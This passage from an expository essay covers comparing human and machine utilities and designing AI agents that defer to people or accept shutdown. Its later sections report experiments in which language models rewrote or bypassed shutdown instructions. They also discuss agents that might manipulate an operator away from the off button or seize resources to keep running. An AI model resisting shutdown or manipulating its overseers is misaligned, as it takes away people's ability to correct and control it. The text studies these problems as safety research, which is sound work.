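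It does no better with W, though. If all four outcomes count equally, k is about 0.1 and X wins again. A designer could give unlikely outcomes less weight when calculating the variance, but Z wins only if W gets less than about 1/1,700 of the total weight. Somebody has to choose those weights, and the utility functions don't determine them.

Equal say may also be the wrong goal. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that rules that give every agent equal say may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. These rules also ignore the emotions and other features we ordinarily use to judge how badly someone wants something.

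### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that doesn't need k. It measures each party's gain over a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree, and selects the lottery with the highest product of the two gains. Multiplying the machine's utilities by k multiplies every product by k, so it doesn't change which lottery has the highest product.

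Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to both parties. A lottery that yields Z with probability q and X otherwise is worth 1 − 0.6q to the human and 0.7q to the machine. The product of these values, 0.7q(1 − 0.6q), is highest when q is 5/6, and no lottery that includes Y does better. The solution is therefore Z with probability 5/6 and X with probability 1/6. Adding W to the list doesn't change the solution, as long as W isn't the fallback.

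The method needs an agreed fallback instead of a common scale, and the result depends on that fallback. If the machine could secure 0.5 for itself without the human's cooperation, leaving the human with 0, the solution would be Z with probability 5/6 and Y with probability 1/6. If the human could credibly threaten to bring about W, the solution would be X for certain.

Shulman and Bostrom see some merit in bargaining, since powerful parties may refuse to cooperate under a rule that ignores their alternatives. But they warn that it comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the vulnerable. A designer may be able to use Nash's solution to work out which deal two self-interested parties would accept, but not to measure whose preference is stronger. The designer will also often decide what the machine can do if no agreement is reached.

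### Harsanyi's theorem

So far we have no reason to add utilities in the first place. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. His aggregation theorem concerns the preferences that a designer adopts on behalf of a group, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each party's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If some party prefers one lottery and no party prefers the other, the group prefers it as well.

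The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' functions, with positive weights and possibly an added constant. The assumption about indifference means that a lottery's score for the group depends only on its utility to the human and its utility to the machine. The axioms mean that an even chance of two lotteries scores halfway between them, and similarly for other probabilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies both conditions.

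As Shulman and Bostrom note, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so every positive k is compatible with it. The theorem does rule out using Nash's product as the group's utility. Nash's product ranks a particular lottery between X and Z strictly above both of them, but the expected utility of a lottery always lies between the utilities of its prizes.

The assumption about the group's preferences is disputable. When k is 1, X, Y and a coin toss between them all score 1. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both parties a chance. A designer who agrees has to reject the independence axiom for the group, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

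### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi also proposed a way to find the weights. People seem able to say whether they would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another, with that person's tastes included. Philosophers call these extended preferences. Suppose a judge has no preference between two gambles:

- an even chance of being the human or the machine in a world where X happens
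- an even chance of being the human or the machine in a world where Y happens

If the judge's extended preferences satisfy the axioms, the human's loss in moving from X to Y must equal the machine's gain, so k is 1. Another judge might be indifferent only at different odds of being the machine, which would imply a different k.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think it makes sense to prefer being somebody else, even though this is impossible. They use the philosopher David Lewis's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he himself is Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume, so his delusion is about who he is. If we can make sense of that belief, we can make sense of a preference for being Hume. Someone can have this preference while knowing it can't come true, just as an incurably ill person can prefer to be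 well.

It is harder to decide whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi thought that everyone's would agree if we described each life fully enough, including the causes of the person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reject this with an example from John Broome, in which Olga values scholarship and Neil values high earnings. Olga would rather have an academic's life with an academic's tastes than a banker's life with a banker's tastes and upbringing. Neil prefers the reverse. They still disagree because the causes of their own preferences shape how they judge the two lives, even when the descriptions include the causes of each person's tastes.

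This disagreement could make the comparisons inconsistent. Applied to a human and a machine, Greaves and Lederman's argument runs as follows. Suppose both parties prefer world 1 to world 2 for themselves. Suppose also that everyone would rather be the human in world 2 than the machine in world 1, and would rather be the machine in world 2 than the human in world 1. If well-being follows each party's own preferences and also respects unanimous extended preferences, then:

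1. The human in world 1 is better off than the human in world 2.
2. The human in world 2 is better off than the machine in world 1.
3. The machine in world 1 is better off than the machine in world 2.
4. The machine in world 2 is better off than the human in world 1.

This is a cycle, so at least one of the assumptions that produce it has to change. The natural repair is to require that when people judge what it would be like to be someone, they adopt that person's own ranking of the possibilities. But ordinary standards of rationality allow Olga to think so little of a banker's preferences that she would want them frustrated if she had them.

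Greaves and Lederman consider two stronger standards. One requires a rational, informed person to rank a life at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good. This secures the repair, but if rational people can disagree about how to rank two lives, then neither life is better and the two are not equally good. A single rational person who regards education as a curse would make an educated life incomparable with an otherwise identical uneducated one. Admitting artificial judges with unusual preferences would presumably make more lives incomparable.

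The other standard requires rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. Rational people then agree about which life is better, but the account becomes circular. One life is better because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life.

They suggest two alternatives for someone who wants to base well-being on preferences. One is to treat strength of preference as a basic psychological fact that can be compared between individuals. This would determine k if such facts exist, but it wouldn't tell us how to measure them in a machine. The other is to compare the structure of the two rankings, for example by counting each outcome's position from the bottom. In the budget example, the two parties rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, so each outcome's positions add up to 4 and all three tie. This rule also ignores what the parties'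 choices between lotteries revealed about their preferences.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further and rejects the view that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he argues that the only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is to score each person's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0. He considers this rule unfair, and he thinks a view of well-being is untenable if it permits no ethically acceptable comparisons.

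In a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub denies that Hausman has shown this rule to be the only one. She adds that his standard for an acceptable view of well-being, if correct, would also count against other plausible views. The variance rule is at least another candidate, though Hausman could fairly ask why equal variance is any less arbitrary than equal range. If Hausman is right, a designer has to compare something other than preferences, such as pleasure and pain, which a machine may lack even if it has preferences.

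### Comparing across species and substrates

People compare one another's interests every day without solving any of these problems. Some philosophers attribute our success to our shared biology. Human livers work in much the same way because of natural selection and shared ancestry, and the same may be true of our utility functions. In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) finds this argument inadequate because culture, as well as genes, shapes human minds. He argues that a fuller account, in which genes, culture and technology evolve together, still supports some comparisons.

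Neither version of the argument easily applies to a machine. A language model learns from human culture, so it may describe strong and weak preferences just as people do, regardless of how strong its own preferences are, if it has any.

*Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) discusses how to compare the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as carbon and silicon. Their approach is to estimate each being's welfare range, from the worst it can fare to the best, and then where it currently stands within that range. Suppose an elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's is −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be scores −0.09, while an ant that is 50% as badly off as it can be scores −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, although the ant is closer to its own minimum. A rule that gave every being the same range would wrongly rank the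 ant as worse off.

The ranges have to come from evidence outside the preferences. For animals, researchers might use an observable feature that plausibly tracks the intensity of experience, such as how much information a nervous system can process. This relies on the animals' experiences having similar structures, functions and origins. A machine's experiences, if it has any, may share none of these with ours, so the same amount of processing might go with far more or far less intense experience.

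Fischer and Sebo are still cautiously optimistic, for four reasons:

- Scholars have previously doubted comparisons between people, and then between species, and researchers found usable methods for both.
- Rough comparisons are often enough. If a fire threatens an elephant and an ant, a rescuer doesn't need exact numbers.
- Future AI systems may be able to describe their experiences reliably, which ants can't do.
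- Some theories base welfare on things that are easier to observe than experiences, such as motivation.

The first reason is weak, because each earlier success relied on a similarity that the next case may lack. The third would help less than it seems to, because even a completely honest machine that reports a pain of 7 out of 10 gives only its position on its own scale, and we need to know the length of that scale. The second is the most convincing, since it only requires the designer to find decisions that don't depend on an exact value of k.

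### Digital minds with very strong claims

If comparisons are possible, they may not favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They list nine ways digital minds might become one. For example, a mind running on fast hardware could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Another could need far fewer resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life.

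Stronger preferences are one of the less certain ways a digital mind could benefit more than a human from the same resources, because comparing strength requires a common scale. A designer could also build a mind whose preferences are very easy to satisfy. If it wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars, it would have everything it wanted from the start. Shulman and Bostrom observe that some philosophers don't count preferences they consider unreasonable, but a digital mind might also easily satisfy preferences for friendship or knowledge.

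Even if every mind has equal say, the number of minds affects the outcome. In the budget example, Z wins when there is one machine and k equals 1. If the machine makes a copy of itself with the same utilities, the totals become 1 for X, 2 for Y and 1.8 for Z, so Y wins. Normalizing each mind separately therefore gives a machine a reason to copy itself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone able to duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If the two machines share one machine's voting power, Z wins again, though the second machine could reasonably object that it is a separate being with its own interests.

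If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything, even if humanity died out. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a future with vastly more wealth, in which the digital minds get 99.99% of the resources and humans get 0.01%. They estimate that, compared with the best outcome by each standard, this would be about 99.99% as good for a utilitarian and perhaps more than 90% as good from an ordinary human perspective.

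The case for the compromise also doesn't depend much on the common scale. Suppose the digital minds' utility is proportional to their share of resources, and that humans score 1 with everything, 0.9 with the compromise and 0 with nothing. If k is the scale factor for the digital minds, the compromise scores 0.9 + 0.9999k. It beats giving humans everything when k is above about 0.1, and it beats giving digital minds everything when k is below 9,000. A designer could therefore be very unsure about the strength of the digital minds' claims and still know which policy to choose. Shulman and Bostrom say the hard part is making sure that neither side can later abandon the deal.

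### Partial comparability

The economist Amartya Sen generalized this kind of reasoning in 1970. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's utility against anyone else's. Sen therefore allowed a set of possible weightings and ranked one option above another only when it was better under every weighting in the set. This is the same unanimity requirement as for a set of utility functions, except that the functions now differ in how much each party counts.

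If we know only that the machine's scale factor lies between 0.9 and 1.3, Z has the highest total across that range, so the designer can choose it. If the factor could be anything from 0.5 to 2, X has the highest total at 0.5 and Y has the highest at 2, and the method can't rank any two of the three options.

Even this wide range lets the designer rule out a coin toss between X and Y. The toss is worth 0.5 to each party, so the human prefers it to Z and the machine prefers Z to it. Because they disagree, their separate preferences could not justify ruling it out. The combined totals can, since they are 0.5 + 0.5k for the toss and 0.4 + 0.7k for Z. These are equal when k is 0.5, and Z's total is greater for every higher value.

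One view is that the range of scale factors should widen as minds become more different, because comparisons between them become vaguer. Two identical brains in the same state are equally well off, assuming that comparisons within one brain make sense. Changing one of them slightly introduces a little vagueness, and further changes usually add more. Suppose the scale factor starts at 1 and each change could raise or lower it by up to 10%. After one change, the factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and Z is still best. After two, it could be as low as 0.81, where X is best. After ten, it could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 2.6. Vagueness doesn't always accumulate, since undoing a change should also undo the vagueness it caused. But a machine that developed separately from humans could be a very large number of changes away from a human brain.

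In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) develops a model that could accommodate incommensurable preferences. He describes each individual by a psychological state, such as their desires and memories, and a physical state, such as their health and wealth. He ranks combinations of these states, but leaves many pairs of combinations unranked. Someone healthy and safe is better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever, whatever their personalities. But two people in similar circumstances may be impossible to rank.

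Pivato supports this with the comparisons people make within their own lives. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than they do now, or decide to have therapy that will change what they want. In both cases they compare their own mind at two different times. One of Pivato's constructions assumes that people can accurately compare only minds close to their own, and combines these local comparisons into a larger ranking wherever they are consistent. Connecting a human with a machine this way would require a series of intermediate minds, and the comparison could become vaguer with each one.

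The parties' own preferences may also leave some options unranked. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's result to parties that each have a set of utility functions. Roughly, if the group must respect every ranking the parties share, each function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each party's set.

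These gaps add to the uncertainty about the scale. Suppose the human can't rank Z precisely against lotteries between X and Y, so any utility from 0.3 to 0.5 is admissible for Z. With a scale factor of 0.9, Z totals between 0.93 and 1.13 and X totals 1, so the designer can't rank them. When the human's preferences were complete, a scale factor range of 0.9 to 1.3 was narrow enough to settle the choice, but now Z is best or tied for best under every admissible function only if the scale factor is exactly 1.

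## Designing an agent when no single utility function fits

An agent still has to act even if its designer can't write down a single utility function for it. The designer could make the agent uncertain about its objective, let a person overrule it, deliberately leave gaps in its preferences, or have it follow agreed norms instead of anyone's preferences.

### Uncertain objectives

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued for uncertainty in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). He starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field have proved that some sets of plausible judgements can't all be true. Here is a simple case, in which 100 stands for an excellent life and anything just above 0 for a life barely worth living:

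| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| Small | 1 million people at 100 |
| Mixed | The same million at 101, and 999 million others at 1 |
| Large | 1 billion people at 2 |

Mixed seems better than Small, because everyone in Small gains a little and the extra people have lives worth living. Large seems better than Mixed, because it has the same number of people, higher total wellbeing and no inequality. But most people think Small is better than Large. These judgements form a cycle, so any utility function over the three worlds contradicts at least one of them.

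Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. He suggests a partial order as one replacement, which leaves some pairs unranked. In this example, the machine has to leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. If it omitted only the comparison between Small and Large, the other two judgements would still imply, by transitivity, that Large is better.

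He also suggests using a probability distribution over complete rankings. Each ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. The machine must therefore assign at least one judgement a one-third or greater chance of being wrong. For n judgements that can't all be true, the minimum is 1/n.

You could instead treat the cycle as a reason to give up one of the judgements. A utilitarian who adds up welfare accepts that Large is best and so has a utility function for all three worlds. Eckersley's proposal is more attractive to a designer who doesn't want to settle the question for everyone else.

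The machine still has to act, and the obvious ways of using the probabilities lead to the same problem. If each judgement has a two-thirds chance of being right, following the more probable side of each comparison produces the original cycle. Another option is to give each ranking its own utility function and average them, but this requires normalizing them to a common scale, and the resulting single function must contradict at least one of the judgements.

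A more cautious machine could act only on judgements whose probability is above some threshold, and otherwise ask a person. Any threshold of two-thirds or more prevents this cycle, but preventing longer cycles requires higher thresholds. Ten judgements that can't all be true can each have a probability of 90%, much as each option in Hájek and Rabinowicz's cycles is "almost better" than the next. With a very high threshold, the machine would ask about nearly everything.

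Eckersley proved the lower bounds on uncertainty. His claims about how uncertain objectives relate to severe accidents are conjectures.

### An assistant that can defer

Whether a machine will leave a decision to a person depends on what it expects to gain by doing so. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing their utility function, and learns about it from their choices. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used one to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks the game so that the person first sends the robot a record of their preferences.

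Suppose a customer-service robot is deciding whether to issue a refund. It estimates a 60% chance that the refund is worth 10 to its manager and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can issue the refund, do nothing, or defer to the manager, who either approves the refund or switches the robot off. Issuing the refund has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the manager never makes mistakes, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop a bad refund. If she makes the wrong decision one time in five, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still more than the robot would get by issuing the refund without asking.

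Suppose the robot is certain that the refund is worth 10. Issuing it scores 10, but deferring to the same manager scores only 8, because she will wrongly refuse one time in five. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot always does at least as well by deferring. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about her utility, deferring is never its best option. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how often she is wrong.

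This matters because a robot can be certain but wrong. A system that learns a single best estimate of someone's utility, as an ordinary neural network does, acts as though that estimate were true. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, such a robot never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough estimate of their uncertainty sometimes did. Penalizing the robot for using the person's time makes this worse, because a robot that is certain then won't consult even someone who never makes mistakes.

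The proofs assume that the robot cares only about the person's utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and knows how noisy her choices are. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge Garber and colleagues' point that the guarantees can fail if the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world. A robot that thinks it knows more about fraud than its manager may conclude that she refused because she has the facts wrong. This seems a serious limitation for a robot that people use because it knows things they don't.

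### Why forced choices look like mistakes

Now suppose the person's preferences are incomplete, and she has the town planner's two utility functions for parkland and cycle paths. She can't rank 11 hectares of parkland against 10 kilometres of path, because the parkland scores higher on the first function (6.6 to 4) and the path scores higher on the second (6 to 4.4). But the robot's designers make her choose between them, as do most people who collect preference data for language models.

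Benavoli and colleagues assume that she settles such choices by averaging her two functions with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. If x leads y by d₁ under her first function and by d₂ under her second, then

P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1−t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where t is her average weight on the first function, τ is the spread of that weight, and Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier to fit language models' choices. Here d₁ is 2.6 and d₂ is −1.6. If her weight averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.1, she picks the park about 88% of the time.

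Her choices vary only because the question required an answer she didn't have, not because she made mistakes. But a robot that assumes she has one utility function interprets them as the choices of someone who values the park at 5.5 and the path at 5, and who makes a mistake about one time in eight. If the robot is certain of those values, it expects 5.5 from building the park and 5.44 from asking her, so it doesn't ask.

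Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure for aligning language models is flawed from the start. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the result, which concerns robots that are certain. An uncertain robot may still defer to someone who seems unreliable, although it has less reason to.

The researchers propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and learning several utility functions instead of one. In a small demonstration, a program recovered the shapes of two hidden functions from 100 choices among 60 options, where the simulated person could keep both options when the functions disagreed. The researchers then prove that if the person makes no mistakes, the robot has no other action that would be better for her under every function than deferring to her.

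This guarantee is weaker than the original. Suppose the town already has a contract for 10 hectares of parkland, and the robot proposes to replace it with 10 kilometres of path, which the person can't rank against the park. If the robot defers, she keeps the park, since the researchers assume that she approves only improvements. If the robot acts alone, she gets the path. Neither result is better under both functions, so the theorem permits deferring but doesn't rule out building the path without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided robot takes no action, but the designer has to add that as a separate rule, and in this example only that rule stops the robot from building the path without asking.

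### Putting shutdown instructions first

Benavoli and colleagues use a different structure for shutdown instructions, partly in response to an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. In that experiment, language models saw a notice that they would be shut down when they moved on to the next task. Some models rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it came from the user.

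The researchers want a robot that never blocks a shutdown it has been told to carry out and never causes one it hasn't been told to carry out. They also want its ranking of tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutting down, and vice versa. If there are finitely many tasks and the preferences are complete, this independence implies that utility is the sum of two numbers, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task. If the first number were fixed, it would favor the same choice whatever anyone told the robot, so it has to depend on the instruction, as a bonus for doing what the person asked.

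No finite bonus for obedience is always large enough to make a robot accept shutdown. Suppose obedience is worth 100, and each task the robot could finish by ignoring a shutdown instruction is worth 30. The robot obeys when three tasks are left, because resisting would gain it only 90, but it resists when four are left, because it would gain 120. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 20, so the robot could no longer rank tasks by value. The solution is lexicographic preferences, which rank options by obedience first and compare task value only when obedience is equal.

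The design works within this model, but the model assumes the robot knows for certain whether each option obeys the instruction. In practice, almost anything the robot does could slightly change the chance that a shutdown succeeds. The top layer would then decide everything, as it did for the machine that gave up $5 million over a minute difference in risk. Benavoli and colleagues reply that "shut down when told" is much clearer than a rule like "do not kill", and that other systems can take over safely, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. This addresses what happens after the shutdown, but not the small changes in probability before it.

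The other difficulty is that the person has already decided what to instruct before the robot acts. A robot that expects to accomplish less once it is off could fully satisfy its top layer by talking her out of pressing the button. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't modelled decisions over time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. They leave how to build such a system to future work.

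### Gaps on purpose

Another approach is to give the agent no preference about when it is shut down. Elliott Thornley proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both behaviors only by being exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and any small improvement to one of them would end that indifference.

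*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's history up to its shutdown. The agent can prefer one history to another only if they are equally long. For example, it prefers a long history with four coins to an equally long one with two, but has no preference between either of these and a short history with one coin. In this design, "no preference" means the agent chooses at random.

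It may sound as though this agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent never regards any length as completely impossible, since it could then never change its mind, whatever the evidence. Outside simple test environments, its options are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, with different probabilities. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can either allow a shutdown or pay one paperclip to make it less likely:

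| | If shut down early | If shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting gives it an expected 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips than resisting, whether it is shut down early or late, so it allows the shutdown. He calls this property Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up paperclips to shift probability between lengths.

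To get from gaps to Neutrality, he also needs the condition that an agent with no preference among some outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. In his example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide your free flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

The example is convincing, but the condition is more demanding than it looks. The town planner has no preference between 10 hectares of park and 10 kilometres of path. Suppose it faces a lottery with a 10% chance of the park and a 90% chance of the path, and can reverse those odds by making both prizes 1% smaller. The swap raises its first utility function from 4.2 to about 5.7, so the planner has no preference about making it. An agent whose gaps come from a set of utility functions might therefore also give something up to avoid shutdown.

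Thornley also argues that training would instil Neutrality. If a robot fetching coffee bribes the barista to hand it the left cup instead of an identical right one, it wastes its user's money, and developers will train it not to. This is plausible for coffee cups, but for shutdown it means that Neutrality depends on what the developers reward as well as on the agent's competence.

A stronger version, Neutrality+, covers cases where one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. For each option, the agent adds up its expected utility at each possible length, ignoring how probable each length is, and it takes the option with the highest total. In the paperclip example, allowing scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves roughly as you would if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you died.

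The guarantee covers only cases where resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. Suppose the agent could resist by taking over another factory, which would still leave it with no paperclips if it were shut down early but give it 6 if it were shut down late. Resisting would then score 6, and the agent would resist. Its aim would be to gain the factory rather than to live longer, but the operators would be no better off.

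### Training an agent to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested a way of training such agents in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent collects coins before a set shutdown time, which it can delay by stepping on a button.

The reward function is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same board many times without being able to remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

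λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Dividing by m makes collecting everything in a short game worth as much as collecting everything in a long one.

The first factor penalizes repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and in four rounds the agent has chosen the short game three times and the long game once. In the fifth round, a perfect short game earns 0.9 and a perfect long game earns about 1.11. The agent would earn more by picking whichever length it has used less, but it can't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can in that game. The researchers prove that every optimal policy has this form.

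Two scores, neutrality and usefulness, measure how close an agent comes to the intended behavior. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90/10 split, and 0 if the agent always picks the same length. This differs from Neutrality in the paperclip example, which concerned paying costs. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

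Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, asked whether the training carries over to new situations. They used two standard learning algorithms to train neural-network agents on 976 small boards, then tested the agents on 200 others. The agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents trained to collect as many coins as possible. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps the agents from memorizing the training boards.

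They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the task. A typical prompt describes a coin worth 2 within reach and a coin worth 4 that the model can reach only by pressing the button, then lists five courses of action. Half the time, the ideal model takes the coin worth 2 without pressing the button, and the other half, it presses the button and takes the coin worth 4. On new prompts, the model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

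These results show that training with the reward function can produce an unusual pattern of choice, and that the pattern extends to similar problems. The two scores don't measure whether an agent would refuse to give up resources to avoid shutdown, the behaviour that matters for safety. The trainers also had to know how many coins were available at each length. Cullen and colleagues say that a rough estimate is enough, but even roughly estimating the most a research assistant could accomplish in a week may be hard.

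### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these agents forgo too much. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more and lets the agent reach extra coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent randomizes between the two-step and five-step games, however many coins the longer one contains. If the short game offers 2 coins and the long one 1,000, the neutral agent collects 501 on average instead of 1,000. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because its score is measured only against the best it could have done at the length it chose.

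He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they will be richer if they don't, whether or not they go to jail for evasion. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather have kept the $10 whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen, but you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley points out that the argument works only if you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. His agent has no preference like this between a long history and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards.

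This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but Thorstad's complaint is about the people who use the agent, and they may care a lot whether they get 501 coins or 1,000. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness. They reject total coins as a target because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer games, and such an agent is liable to resist shutdown.

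If Thornley is right that real options are lotteries over the same trajectory lengths, the agent shouldn't have to choose by coin toss outside the gridworld. The drawback there would instead be that it would never go out of its way to keep running. It wouldn't spend a minute stopping a cleaner from unplugging it by mistake. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, it wouldn't stop to recharge either. A designer could avoid some of this by counting a shutdown only when a person deliberately caused it. The agent would then forgo only what it could gain by influencing people's decisions to shut it down, and most operators would probably accept that.

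Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When a user prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Two DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's preferences would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful, which is how the assistant with uncertain objectives reasons.

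He is right that much of this resistance looks like confusion about instructions. But the models were solving maths problems and had little to gain by continuing, so the results are weak evidence about agents with long-term goals. The appeal to agents that care about people's preferences also works only if training has largely succeeded. Thornley's design is meant for cases where it hasn't, which is why his example is an agent that cares only about paperclips.

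### Norms in place of preferences

The designs so far keep preferences and change their structure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment because they leave out much of the content of human values. They add that utility functions neglect incommensurability and that expected utility theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate those standards.

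For the town planner, the standards might require it to publish every serious proposal, spend at least a third of its grants on each kind of project over ten years, and leave the final decision to the council. Residents who disagree about parks and paths could all accept these rules. Nobody would need to rank the options, set an exchange rate between hectares and kilometres, or find a common scale for comparing one resident's preferences with another's.

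Negotiated standards don't help when a machine and its users have different concepts. A rule against harming people is useless to a machine whose model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to harm. The outcome of a negotiation also depends on the fallback, as in Nash's bargaining solution, so those who lose least if the talks fail can demand the most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support their proposal with philosophical argument, and it would take experience with negotiated standards to find out how often people can agree on them.

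Wang replies that norms produce hard choices too. Suppose an assistant in a clinic has a duty to be candid with patients and a duty not to distress them. It may have to choose between giving a frightened patient the full prognosis today and waiting until a relative arrives. Neither option has to be better, and phrasing the prognosis slightly more gently wouldn't settle the matter. If the designer gives the two duties exact weights, the assistant will treat the choice as settled anyway, just as it would with a weighted sum of preferences.

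This is a good objection to norms that work like goals, which someone has to weigh against each other, but it is weaker against norms that specify a procedure. A clinic that sees patients in order of arrival doesn't have to decide whose time is worth more, and a rule that the patient chooses when to hear the prognosis would settle the assistant's dilemma without ranking candour against kindness. Choosing the procedure may itself be a hard choice, but people can make it once, in public and in advance, instead of leaving the machine to make it for every patient.
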